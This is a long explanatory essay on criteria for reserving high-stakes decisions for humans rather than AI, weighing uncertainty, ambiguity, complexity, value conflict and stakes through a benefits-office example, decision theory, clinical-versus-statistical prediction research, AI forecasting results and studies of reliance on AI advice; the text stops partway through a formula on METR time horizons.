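# Reserving high-stakes decisions for humans: uncertainty, complexity, value conflict and multiple stakeholders as criteria for limiting AI

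## What does it mean to reserve a decision for humans?

Reserving a decision for humans means requiring that a person make the final choice, even if a machine helps. Legislators, hospitals, employers and software designers all place such limits on artificial intelligence (AI). They usually justify these limits on the grounds that the facts are uncertain, the problem is complex, values conflict, the people affected disagree, or a mistake would be grave and hard to undo. The same arguments apply to a statistical program that scores loan applications and to an AI agent, a newer kind of system that carries out a series of steps on its own. The arguments are older than both kinds of system. In 1960, Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems, was already sorting decisions by whether a fixed procedure could handle them.

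### One payment, three divisions of labour

Suppose a benefits officer has to decide whether to stop a woman's housing allowance. Her bank records show three deposits she never reported. She has lost her entitlement if they are wages, but not if they are loans from her sister.

Under automation, the program decides and acts. It compares the bank records with the woman's claim, stops her allowance and sends her a letter, and the officer hears of the case only if the woman complains. Under recommendation, the program advises and a person decides. The officer sees a note in the file that the deposits are probably wages, and can stop the allowance, let it continue, reduce it, or phone the woman to ask. Under approval, the program proposes an action and carries it out only if a person consents. It has already written the order to stop the allowance, and the officer approves or rejects it.

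These arrangements differ in what happens when nobody acts. If the officer is ill for a week, automation still stops the allowance, while under recommendation or approval the payments continue. Recommendation and approval both reserve the decision because a person makes the final choice, but approval reserves less of it because a yes-or-no screen gives the officer no other options, such as making a phone call. A system that acts unless a person objects in time is automation with a veto, though it can look like approval, because silence counts as consent.

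Engineers have divided the scale into finer levels. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, a study from Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace a ten-level scale, from manual work to full automation, back to 1978. They prefer three modes: automation, augmentation (the AI informs or recommends and the person decides) and collaboration (the person and the machine take turns building on each other's work). Many people now use chatbots in this last way. An officer who has discussed a file with a language model for twenty minutes can't simply accept or reject its advice as a whole, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which parts of the reasoning were hers. The decision is still reserved for a human if she makes the final choice.

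### Four stages of a decision

"Deciding" includes several tasks. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a way to settle which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. In the benefits office, fetching the bank records is gathering, estimating whether the deposits are wages is analysis, picking "stop" or "continue" is choosing, and blocking the transfer is acting.

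An office can automate each of these stages separately. It can automate the gathering, analysis and acting but leave the choice to the officer, so requiring a human decision need not mean doing the other work by hand. Some evidence supports dividing the work this way. In their literature review, Irons and colleagues report that automating the other three stages tends to bring more benefit, fewer problems and readier acceptance than automating the choice. The studies they cite for this appeared between 2014 and 2019, so the finding concerns older automation, not today's language models.

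The stages also overlap. Simon observed that each phase of a decision is itself a decision process, with "wheels within wheels". Before the officer sees the file, somebody has chosen to search bank deposits rather than tenancy records, and how many unexplained deposits should trigger a flag. The officer never sees the claimants whom the program did not flag. Reserving the choosing stage for humans does not reserve those earlier choices, and an AI agent that picks its own searches will make more of them.

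### Prediction and judgement

Even if the analysis is good and the deposits are probably wages, that does not settle whether to stop the allowance. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) formally models this gap between prediction and decision. A decision maker chooses an action x, whose payoff u(x, θ) depends on an unknown state of the world θ. A prediction is a signal s that updates the probabilities of the states to F(θ|s). The decision maker then picks the action that maximises the expected payoff, ∫u(x, θ) dF(θ|s). Standard decision theory assumes that the payoff function u is known. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that finding it out takes effort, and they call this work "judgement".

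Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was honest, the decision would be easy. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer and how bad it would be to pay a thief, and a fraud score doesn't measure either.

Let p be the probability that the woman is not entitled to the housing allowance, g the gain from stopping a payment that ought to stop, and h the harm from stopping one that ought to continue. Stopping is better when p·g is greater than (1 − p)·h, or equivalently when p is above h/(g + h). An office that sets h equal to g will stop the payment when p is above 50%. An office that sets h at nine times g will stop it only when p is above 90%. If both receive the same prediction of 70%, the first will stop the payment and the second will not, and a better predictor would not show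 which office has the right weights.

The formal model of Agrawal and colleagues makes the point more strongly. There is a safe action worth S in every state, and a risky action worth either R or r, where R > S > r. There are two possible states, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ. Nobody has yet worked out what the risky action is worth in either state; in each, the chance that it is worth R is v. The expected value of the risky action is therefore

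μ(vR + (1 − v)r) + (1 − μ)(vR + (1 − v)r) = vR + (1 − v)r.

The choice no longer depends on μ. Even a perfect forecast of the state would not change it, because the two states look alike until someone has judged the payoffs.

In medicine and in court, too, a decision requires more than a prediction. A radiology program might give a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but someone still has to judge what a biopsy is worth in each case. Criminal risk tools predict rearrest, a new conviction or failure to appear in court, and *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judges, notes that a judge may weigh considerations other than any such prediction. *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* (2023) criticizes developers for putting so much effort into reducing prediction error, since this effort may be wasted when they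 have only a rough idea of the utilities of the outcomes.

Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than show, that machines should predict and people should judge. They state this assumption in a footnote and justify it by saying that no AI of the time could work out a utility function that exists in people. The assumption is weaker now that a language model will rank the outcomes of almost any case and give reasons for the ranking. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a shift from easy prediction to easy evaluation. But the claimant or the public might not endorse the model's evaluation.

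Judgement does not have to happen case by case, either. An agency can set the ratio of h to g once, in a policy, and have a program apply it to every file. An earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), tied judgement to decisions whose objective nobody can write in code. On that view, the argument for having a person decide each case, rather than set the policy, is strongest where the payoffs are hard to write down in advance.

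### Where the criteria came from

The features that people now cite against automation entered the literature at different times and for different purposes, and few of the writers had AI in mind.

*A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971) quotes Simon's distinction between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and someone has worked out a definite procedure for it. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is "novel, unstructured and consequential". Simon treated the two as ends of a continuum. He gave three reasons why a decision might have no ready-made method: it has not come up before, its structure is elusive or complex, or it is so important that it deserves individual treatment. One reason can apply without the others. For example, a benefits agency may have an excellent procedure for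 stopping allowances and still think each case too important to decide that way.

Gorry and Scott Morton renamed the categories "structured" and "unstructured" because they wanted terms that depended less on the computer and more on the character of the problem. They applied these terms to Simon's three phases, which he called intelligence (finding that there is a problem), design (working out possible actions) and choice. A problem is fully structured if people can specify an algorithm or decision rule for all three. Their example is a simple warehouse with predictable demand, delivery times and costs. When stock falls below the reorder point, a formula gives the quantity to order. They thought a machine could make much or all of such a decision. In an unstructured problem, a person has to supply judgement, evaluation and insight into what the problem is.

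They also described mixed cases. In one, finding the problem is hard but designing and choosing a solution is easy, so they suggested that a person and a machine search for the problem together and that the computer make the choice. This differs from the usual picture of a reserved decision, in which a person makes the final choice.

A decision's structure has not lasted well as a test of what machines cannot do. New algorithms move the boundary between what machines can and cannot do. Machine learning also moved it, because it does not need anyone to specify the rule. People cannot write down how they recognise a familiar face, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, but a program can learn to do it from photographs paired with names.

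In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Rittel and Webber raised a different objection to calculation. They separated the "tame" problems that science had learned to handle from the "wicked" problems of social policy, which nobody can describe definitively. They argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so they saw no sense in speaking of "optimal solutions" to social problems without severe qualifications first. How harsh a welfare system should be with people who may be cheating is a wicked problem, and it enters every tame case, such as whether three deposits are wages, through the ratio of h to g.

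Rittel and Webber were criticizing professional planners and the scientific method. If their argument works against a machine that looks for the optimum, it works just as well against a human expert who does the same. *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, a later reply, goes further and argues that the dilemmas arise from the way institutions are set up, that better administrative methods cannot remove them, and that officials should treat public opposition as a chance to learn. Replacing a computer program with an official would not meet that demand.

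The version closest to current debates about AI comes from management research. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, Jarrahi (2018) described organisational decisions as marked by uncertainty, complexity and equivocality. He assigned complexity largely to machines, which can process more information, and uncertainty and equivocality to people, whose approach he considered more holistic and intuitive. *An Unexpected Colleague* (2024), a profile of him in the University of North Carolina magazine Endeavors, illustrates uncertainty with a company choosing between two investors, one offering freedom and the other more money. It describes equivocality as several parties being unable to agree on a plan, which people handle by negotiating and building support.

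Jarrahi called the human role in uncertainty and equivocality "unquestionable". His article makes a conceptual argument and does not measure whether people handle uncertainty better. Irons and colleagues nonetheless cite it, with two other works, for the principle that greater uncertainty is more reason to keep a person involved, and they build a scoring rubric from principles of this kind.

### The five criteria

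The older categories overlap and use the same words differently, so it helps to fix the terms.

- Uncertainty means not knowing what the facts are or what an option will lead to. The officer does not know whether the deposits are wages, or whether the woman will lose her flat. Ambiguity belongs beside it: there are several defensible readings of what the problem or the goal is. Is the office punishing a failure to report, or finding out whether someone needs help with her rent? Another bank statement may cure the uncertainty but will not cure the ambiguity. "Equivocality" is the management researchers' word for ambiguity, although the magazine profile of Jarrahi stretches it to cover disagreement as well.
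- Complexity is the number of parts in a task, their dependence on one another, and how much they change while the task is under way. A claim with four benefits that interact, for a household whose members keep moving in and out, is complex even if every fact about it is known.
- In a value conflict, serving one value means giving up some of another. Protecting public money from wrongful claims and protecting tenants from wrongful stops pull against each other at any given level of accuracy.
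- Stakeholder disagreement is disagreement among the people whose interests the decision affects, whether or not they take part in it. It differs from value conflict, since one official alone in a room can face a value conflict, and two people with the same values can disagree about the facts or simply want the same money.
- Stakes are how much is lost if the decision is wrong. Reversibility, which is how far, how fast and at what cost anyone can undo the effects, goes with them. The agency can repay a missed month of allowance. It may not be able to give back the flat.

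### Worse decisions, or decisions that are not the machine's to make

People who appeal to these criteria often conflate two claims, though different evidence bears on each. The performance claim is that a machine would decide worse than a person. The authority claim is that a machine should not decide even if it would decide better.

The performance claim can be tested by measurement. The profile of Jarrahi cites a study of lymph-node images in which the AI alone had an error rate of 7.5%, pathologists alone 3.5%, and the two together 0.5%. Figures like these are a good reason to keep the pathologist for that task and that system, but they are weak evidence about the next system. Anyone who reserves a decision for humans because of such figures has to be ready to give up that reservation when the figures change.

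The authority claim rests on other grounds, such as responsibility. Irons and colleagues report the view that people should control the decisions they have to answer for, especially when the stakes are high. They also mention that most publishers forbid authors to automate manuscript writing, though a language model can technically do it. A better model would not by itself lift such a ban.

Whether a criterion supports the performance claim or the authority claim depends partly on whether there is a standard for calling a decision worse. There is one for deciding whether the deposits were wages, because the facts may come out later. If Rittel and Webber are right, there may be no agreed standard for weighing a wrongful stop against a wrongful payment. So uncertainty and complexity mostly support the performance claim, while value conflict and stakeholder disagreement mostly support the authority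 claim. High stakes appear in both kinds of argument. Parasuraman and colleagues advised only low to moderate automation of high-stakes choices because a person who has to take over from a failing machine may have lost track of the situation, which is a point about performance. Someone who thinks no program should have the power to put a family out of its home is making a point about authority.

Whether people or machines make a decision in practice is poor evidence for either claim. In a model by Agrawal and colleagues, people delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have led to a better decision.

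The authority claim still holds as machines improve, but acting on it does more harm compared with using the machine. If officers wrongly stop five of every hundred allowances they review and a program would wrongly stop two, reserving the decision for officers means three more households lose their rent money. Whoever defends the reservation owes those households an explanation of what they got in return.

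## Does uncertainty or ambiguity call for a human decision?

Many writers on automation hold that the more uncertain a decision is, the more reason there is to keep a person involved. Jarrahi shares this view, as do Irons and colleagues, who explain that uncertainty makes both people and machines slower and less accurate, but people can use experience, rules of thumb and intuition to find a good enough answer. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people and automation share work, holds a similar view. In *Man versus machine or man + machine?* (2014), she added expertise and uncertainty to an older classification of behaviour, and rated skill-based behaviour, such as keeping a vehicle in its lane, the best candidate for automation. According to the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018), she said at a later workshop that tasks are especially hard to automate when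 they depend on expertise under high uncertainty. The difficulty of automating these tasks doesn't show how well people do them.

Irons and colleagues define uncertainty as a person's perceived inability to predict accurately. This definition covers situations that have little in common. A bank may know that four in a hundred borrowers of a certain kind default, but not whether a particular one will. A case may be unlike any in a program's training data. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. Under ambiguity, the facts may be clear while several readings of the goal are defensible. The claim that uncertainty or ambiguity calls for a human decision holds in only some of these situations.

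### Noisy outcomes with known odds

Researchers have compared human judgement with statistical formulas since the 1920s, and people have generally done worse. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace this work to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than this count did, but they predicted failure much worse and left many cases undecided.

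In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, although Meehl had scored one for the clinicians that should have counted as a tie. The clinicians often had more information than the formula. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and high-school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

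*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of 136 studies on health and human behaviour. Mechanical predictions, meaning those that a formula, table or program would reproduce exactly, were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Grove and Meehl write that they counted a study as a win for either method only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinicians and 64 were ties. The researchers had hoped to identify fields in which clinicians do better, but the eight studies had no obvious feature in common.

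The formula and the clinicians tied in nearly half the studies, so the formula often has no advantage in accuracy, though it is usually cheaper. Grove and Meehl left out studies that let clinicians pass on hard cases while the formula had to predict every one. Leaving these out made the comparison fair, but it means the meta-analysis does not measure how well people do when they choose which cases to take.

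Simple formulas can outperform trained professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attribute much of the difference to consistency. Kahneman had studied the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, and they were surprised to agree on most points. They cite a 1970 study in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality-test profiles. He then fitted a statistical model to each clinician's answers and ran it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model used only the clinician's own weighting of the test scores, but applied it the same way every time.

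Consistency matters most when the cues are weak, because day-to-day variation in a person's judgment can easily hide a small signal. Kahneman and Klein therefore expect algorithms to clearly outperform people where outcomes are hard to predict, contrary to the common claim that uncertainty calls for a human decision. They expect the same where outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, as with automatic trains in airports, because people's attention lapses.

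Bail decisions are a harder test, because more is at stake and judges see things that are not in the file. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a machine-learning program that predicts what defendants will do if released before trial. In one simulation, following the program cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

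These comparisons are difficult because when the program would release someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows how that person would have behaved. Researchers can't assume that the person would have acted like released defendants with similar records, since the judge may have noticed something in court. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release more of them, so more outcomes are known. Researchers can start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, have the program jail the riskiest until the jailing rate equals that of the strict judges, and compare the remaining crime with the crime under the strict judges.

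Judges may also have aims that the prediction leaves out, such as preventing violence in particular or avoiding racial inequity. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the program could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. These results come from simulations, not from a court that used the program.

Someone still has to decide how much jailing is justified to prevent a given amount of crime, just as the benefits office has to set the ratio of h to g. But doubt about what a particular defendant will do is a reason to use the formula.

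### Cases unlike the training data

Suppose a river floods and the government pays each affected household a one-off grant. A program trained on data from years without such grants may classify the deposit as wages, a mistake that a benefits officer who had read about the flood would not make.

Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms have this weakness. Their requirements for using an algorithm include confidence in the list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. After the flood there are no similar cases, and the conditions have changed.

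This shows that the program is unreliable, but a person may be too. Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

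The second condition fails in a novel case because nobody has had the chance to practise. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. The commander's intuitions come from other fires, but they may feel just as convincing in this one. Kahneman and Klein argue that people cannot tell by how an intuition feels whether it is skilled, so confidence is a poor guide.

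Experts can, however, notice when a case is unusual. Klein stresses that some physicians recognise when a patient fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. This is a good reason to have a person who can interrupt the routine, but a weaker reason to think that person will then choose well. Irons and colleagues cite a proposal that people and AI should work through novel cases together, because neither has a ready solution.

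The benefits officer may not meet the second condition even in ordinary cases. If she stops the woman's allowance and the woman does not appeal, the officer may never learn that the deposits were loans. Twenty years of such decisions could therefore make her more confident but no more accurate.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The flood example depends on the program having no access to the news. A language model with a search tool could read about the flood as easily as the officer. Forecasting contests test something close to this ability, because entrants must predict particular future events, often with few close precedents.

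Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February that people still outperformed AI models. It projected that AI could overtake its user community by April 2026 and its selected professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, competing against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The newspaper also cites a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI systems matched superforecasters, the best human forecasters. An earlier study found that superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away.

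In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms explains that parity here means statistically indistinguishable scores, and cautions that tournament results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. A year earlier, the forecaster had doubted that language models were the right tool because they did not seem good at producing insights near the frontiers of human knowledge. The forecaster still thinks the models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience, but now thinks this matters less, because forecasters often use such judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour, and for one question an AI agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

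Forecasting firms can also have their systems practice in a way no person can. They give a system information from before a past event, have it forecast the event, then change its instructions and have it forecast the same event again with no memory of the first attempt. This makes it easier to meet Kahneman and Klein's condition about learning from feedback.

Decisions, however, need conditional forecasts. The officer wants to know what will happen if she stops the allowance, compared with what will happen if she does not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts in the field expect gradual improvement and think that AI still trails the top superforecasters on conditional questions, though they would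 not say how it compares with an average intelligent person.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Families whose allowances stop may lose their flats more often partly because they were already behind with the rent. A forecast based on that pattern would exaggerate the effect of stopping the payment.

The argument that people judge unfamiliar events better than AI is now much weaker for questions that resolve within months. It has more support for forecasts of a decision's effects, though the next round of tests could change that.

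### Deep uncertainty

Forecasting contests that end within a season provide little evidence about who would better forecast the next thirty years. Some writers think people have the advantage over such long periods. The People Space's *How computers and humans can work together most effectively* argues that humans evolved to confront deep uncertainty and should take charge of it, while computers compare options in well-defined problems. However, Kahneman and Klein describe a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting long-term political events. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex.

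If nobody can forecast the outcome, a decision maker can look for a policy that does acceptably well in many possible futures. Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a four-step method for finding such a policy.

1. The people facing the decision list their options, their goals and the things they are unsure about.
2. A computer model works out how each option performs in many possible futures, often thousands, without assigning them probabilities.
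3. Analysts search the results for the conditions under which each option fails.
4. The people facing the decision weigh up these failures, improve the options and run the model again.

Suppose a city's housing office is planning thirty years of shelter for families who lose their homes, and nobody can predict how many families there will be. The office can rent rooms as it needs them, buy land now and build later if necessary, or build a large block now. The table gives invented costs in millions of dollars. Regret, shown in brackets, is the cost of a policy minus the cost of the cheapest policy for that future.

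| Policy | Few families | More families | Many families | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent rooms as needed | 10 (0) | 60 (5) | 200 (105) | 105 |
| Buy land, build if needed | 40 (30) | 55 (0) | 110 (15) | 30 |
| Build now | 90 (80) | 90 (35) | 95 (0) | 80 |

If there are many families, for example, building now is cheapest at 95. Renting rooms would cost 200, so its regret is 105.

An office using minimax regret would buy land, because that policy has the smallest maximum regret. An office that wants the lowest worst-case bill would build now, since its bill would be at most 95, compared with 110 for buying land and 200 for renting. An office that assumes the best case would rent.

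If the office had probabilities, it could choose the option with the lowest expected cost. An expert who gives "few families" an 80% chance and the other futures 10% each would rent, at an expected cost of 34, compared with 48.5 for buying land and 90.5 for building now. An expert who instead gives "many families" an 80% chance would build now, at an expected cost of 94, compared with 97.5 for buying land and 167 for renting. Under deep uncertainty, the office can't tell which expert's probabilities to believe.

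A machine can do much of this work, including generating the futures, estimating the costs and finding how many families must need help before renting becomes the most expensive policy. But the table does not determine which rule to use. If the city would go bankrupt on any bill above 100 million, buying land is too dangerous, and only building now stays within the limit in every future. If the city could borrow the extra 10 million, buying land may be the better choice, because it costs 50 million less than building now if few families need help. How large a loss is tolerable depends on what residents are prepared to give up and on who would go without if the money ran out. A machine could suggest a limit, but it would not bear the loss or be accountable to the people who would.

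The recommendation also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds an insurance contract that would cost the city 300 million in the first two futures and 20 million in the third. Its greatest regret is 290, so minimax regret would never select it. But it reduces the lowest cost in the third future from 95 to 20, which raises the greatest regret of buying land from 30 to 90. The greatest regret of building now stays at 80, so the rule switches to building now. A machine that can add options freely could change its own recommendation this way without changing the cost of any existing policy.

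A report that gives only the recommended policy hides all of these choices. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes research by Virginia Leavell on experts who present AI output to others, and warns that those who overplay it can create illusions of certainty. People can also form such illusions without AI. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and still felt sure after the training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no validity.

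### Ambiguity about the goal

Suppose the benefits office has all the facts. The deposits were wages, the woman did not know she had to report them, she has spent the money, and she will lose her flat if the allowance stops. The office should stop the allowance if its purpose is to enforce the reporting rule, but should perhaps reduce it and let her stay if its purpose is to keep people on low incomes housed.

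In the notation of Agrawal and colleagues, data reduces doubt about the state of the world, θ. Ambiguity leaves two payoff functions, u₁ for enforcement and u₂ for housing. Even if the officer knows θ, the action that maximises u₁(x, θ) may differ from the one that maximises u₂(x, θ). Some evidence, such as records of what the legislature intended, can help the officer choose between the functions. But legislatures often leave the purpose vague because their members could not agree on it, so someone still has to choose.

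The studies in which formulas beat clinicians offer no guidance when the goal is ambiguous, because people have not agreed on a criterion for comparing the officer's decisions with the program's. Grove and Meehl included only studies that scored predictions against an outcome, and Kahneman and Klein require a reliable, measurable criterion before anyone uses an algorithm.

Developers can easily make the choice without noticing. If they train a program to predict unreported income, they have adopted the enforcement reading, perhaps only because the agency has records of unreported income and none of unmet need. A language model can list both readings, argue for each and pick one if asked, and its choice might be as sensible as an official's. The argument for leaving the choice to a human is about authority, because the woman and the taxpayers who fund her allowance can demand reasons from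 an agency head and press for that person's removal.

The agency should usually choose one reading and publish it rather than leave the choice to individual officers, who could give different answers to two tenants with identical deposits. A program could then apply the published reading. Some ambiguities, though, appear only in a particular case. If the woman's sister gave her the money and the woman looks after the sister's children, the money could be a loan, a gift or a wage. Someone has to decide what the rule is for before classifying it, and may also find that the rule's purposes serve values that can't be measured on a common scale.

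### Which situations support reserving the decision

Ambiguity is a reason for people to choose the goal, even if prediction improves. Deep uncertainty is a reason for people to decide which options and futures to consider and how much loss to tolerate, but not to do the calculations themselves. For cases unlike the training data, whether a person should decide depends on how the particular system compares with the particular people who would replace it, and an agency should repeat the comparison whenever either changes. Where the odds are known, uncertainty favours using the formula, so a human decision needs a different justification.

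A designer who rates tasks on a single scale of uncertainty could therefore assign humans and algorithms to the wrong tasks. A loan application and a thirty-year housing plan might both score high. The designer would then assign loan officers to predict defaults, a task that Kahneman and Klein say algorithms should take over, and might never ask the city council how large a loss it could accept.

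## Does complexity call for a human decision?

A single score for complexity would also mislead a designer, and in this case researchers disagree about whether a high score favours a human or a machine. As the first section described, Jarrahi gave complex decisions largely to machines. Irons and colleagues accept that AI can help people gather and analyse information in complex tasks, but report that the more complex a task is, the less it suits full automation. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "complexity" to mean several things.

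### Three kinds of complexity

Wood's theoretical paper *Task complexity* (1986) describes a task by its product, the acts it requires and the information cues a person needs. From these it derives component, coordinative and dynamic complexity. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, show how to count each kind in an experiment where people predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants see a program's prediction and seven facts about the defendant, so component complexity is 8. They make a first guess, read the prediction and make a final guess, so coordinative complexity is 3. Nothing changes while they work, so dynamic complexity is 0.

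Component complexity is the number of separate pieces of information. Suppose a housing allowance depends on twenty facts about a household. A program can weigh all twenty the same way every time, while a person can hold only about five to nine items in mind at once. The load grows quickly if the relations between facts matter too. Salimzadeh and colleagues count each fact and each combination of facts as a cue, so n facts make 2ⁿ − 1 cues, which is 15 for four facts and 4,095 for twelve. Machines have a clear advantage with this kind of complexity if somebody has listed the right facts.

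Coordinative complexity concerns how the parts of a task depend on one another. Suppose the woman receives four benefits, and a cut in one raises a second, which changes the income used to calculate a third. A program can work through this reliably if someone has written down every dependency. An officer may lose track of the calculation, but she may also know of a dependency nobody wrote down, for example that a landlord tolerates late rent only while a claim is open.

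Dynamic complexity arises when the facts or the steps needed change during the task, as when relatives move in and out of the woman's flat while her file is open. Irons and colleagues cite work from 2009 which found that automated systems were brittle when tasks were changing or highly interdependent. That work predates today's AI agents, and people do not handle change well either. Researchers have often used simulated stock-control tasks to illustrate how poorly people understand dynamic systems, according to *Task complexity in individual stock control tasks for laboratory experiments*. A program that checks the tenancy register every hour will notice a new tenant before an officer who reviews the file once a year, but the officer has the advantage when the change does not appear in any register.

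Wood proposed a weighted sum of the three kinds of complexity, but Salimzadeh and colleagues keep them separate because nobody knows how they relate. A designer who gives a task a single complexity score therefore loses the information needed to decide whether a human or an AI should do it.

### Complicated and complex problems

All three of Wood's counts describe the task. In a 2007 Harvard Business Review article, David Snowden and Mary Boone asked instead what a manager can know about cause and effect. Their Cynefin framework calls a problem complicated if experts can work out in advance what an action will do, even if this takes a lot of analysis, and complex if the link between cause and effect becomes clear only afterwards. The framework also includes simple problems, where the right response is obvious, and chaotic ones, where a manager has to act before there is time to look for patterns.

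Calculating the woman's four benefits is complicated, but predicting what will happen if the agency stops allowances a month sooner is complex, because landlords, tenants and charities will respond to the change and to one another. Snowden and Boone advise managers to analyse complicated problems but to probe complex ones by running small experiments that can safely fail and expanding those that work.

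This distinction weakens the argument that people should handle complex problems because they can foresee the effects. If nobody can work out the effects in advance, neither can an experienced official. The agency needs a trial in one district, a way to notice harm and someone with the power to end the trial. A program could design the trial and monitor the results. Deciding what counts as harm is a separate matter, and if people disagree about it, the problem is also wicked in Rittel and Webber's sense.

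Cynefin is a guide for managers and offers no measurements. Two managers can put the same problem in different categories, and a problem can look complicated until the first attempt to solve it changes how people behave.

### How complexity changes reliance on advice

People may handle a complex task badly even when the AI advising them handles it well. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) asked 258 people to plan trips with help from an AI. Participants had to choose the route that would take the least time and money, then saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. Some had to consider four features of each trip, others eight or twelve. Half planned trips for the present with exact information, and half planned trips for two weeks later with ranges and estimates. Each person planned three trips, and the AI gave wrong advice on one of them, so someone who always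 followed it would have been right 67% of the time.

The average results appear in Salimzadeh (2024), in *Living in the Age of AI*, the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment:

| Measure | 4 features | 8 features | 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final choice was correct | 79% | 58% | 61% |
| Switched to the AI's advice after first disagreeing | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first choice | 22% | 33% | 43% |
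| Kept a correct first choice despite wrong advice | 64% | 34% | 38% |

People and the AI together did better than the AI alone with four features, but with eight or twelve, people would have done better by accepting every suggestion. As the task became more complex, they took more of the good advice but became much worse at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Their trust in the AI, as measured by a questionnaire, did not change significantly, so an agency could not find this problem by asking its officers how much they trust the program.

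Accuracy recovered somewhat for the most complex trips when the information was also uncertain. Salimzadeh interprets this as a turning point at which people begin to rely on the AI more appropriately. A simpler explanation is that following the AI more often brings people's scores closer to the AI's. Each participant received only one piece of wrong advice, so these explanations are hard to tell apart.

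Earlier experiments mostly had similar results. Salimzadeh and colleagues describe one in which teams of people and AI performed worse as they had to consider more features, and another in which people shown more facts about apartments found it harder to notice a model's errors in pricing them. A third found no effect, apparently because participants learned as they went along. Groups may react differently from individuals. *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024) found that groups facing highly complex tasks became less accurate but disagreed with the AI more often.

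This evidence is mostly about component complexity. Salimzadeh and colleagues reviewed decision tasks across 127 articles, and 95% of the tasks had a dynamic complexity between 0 and 2. Their measure of coordinative complexity counts steps, including repeated cases, so 210 similar questions about a drinking-glass factory scored 420, which reflects fatigue more than interdependence. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), researchers who measure reliance on AI still often leave out task difficulty.

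### How long a limit on complexity lasts

A rule that reserves decisions for humans because they are "too complex for AI" depends on what AI can do. The best-known measurement of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating that time to the probability that an AI completes the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this probability is 50%.

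In a simple version of this curve, the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵏ),

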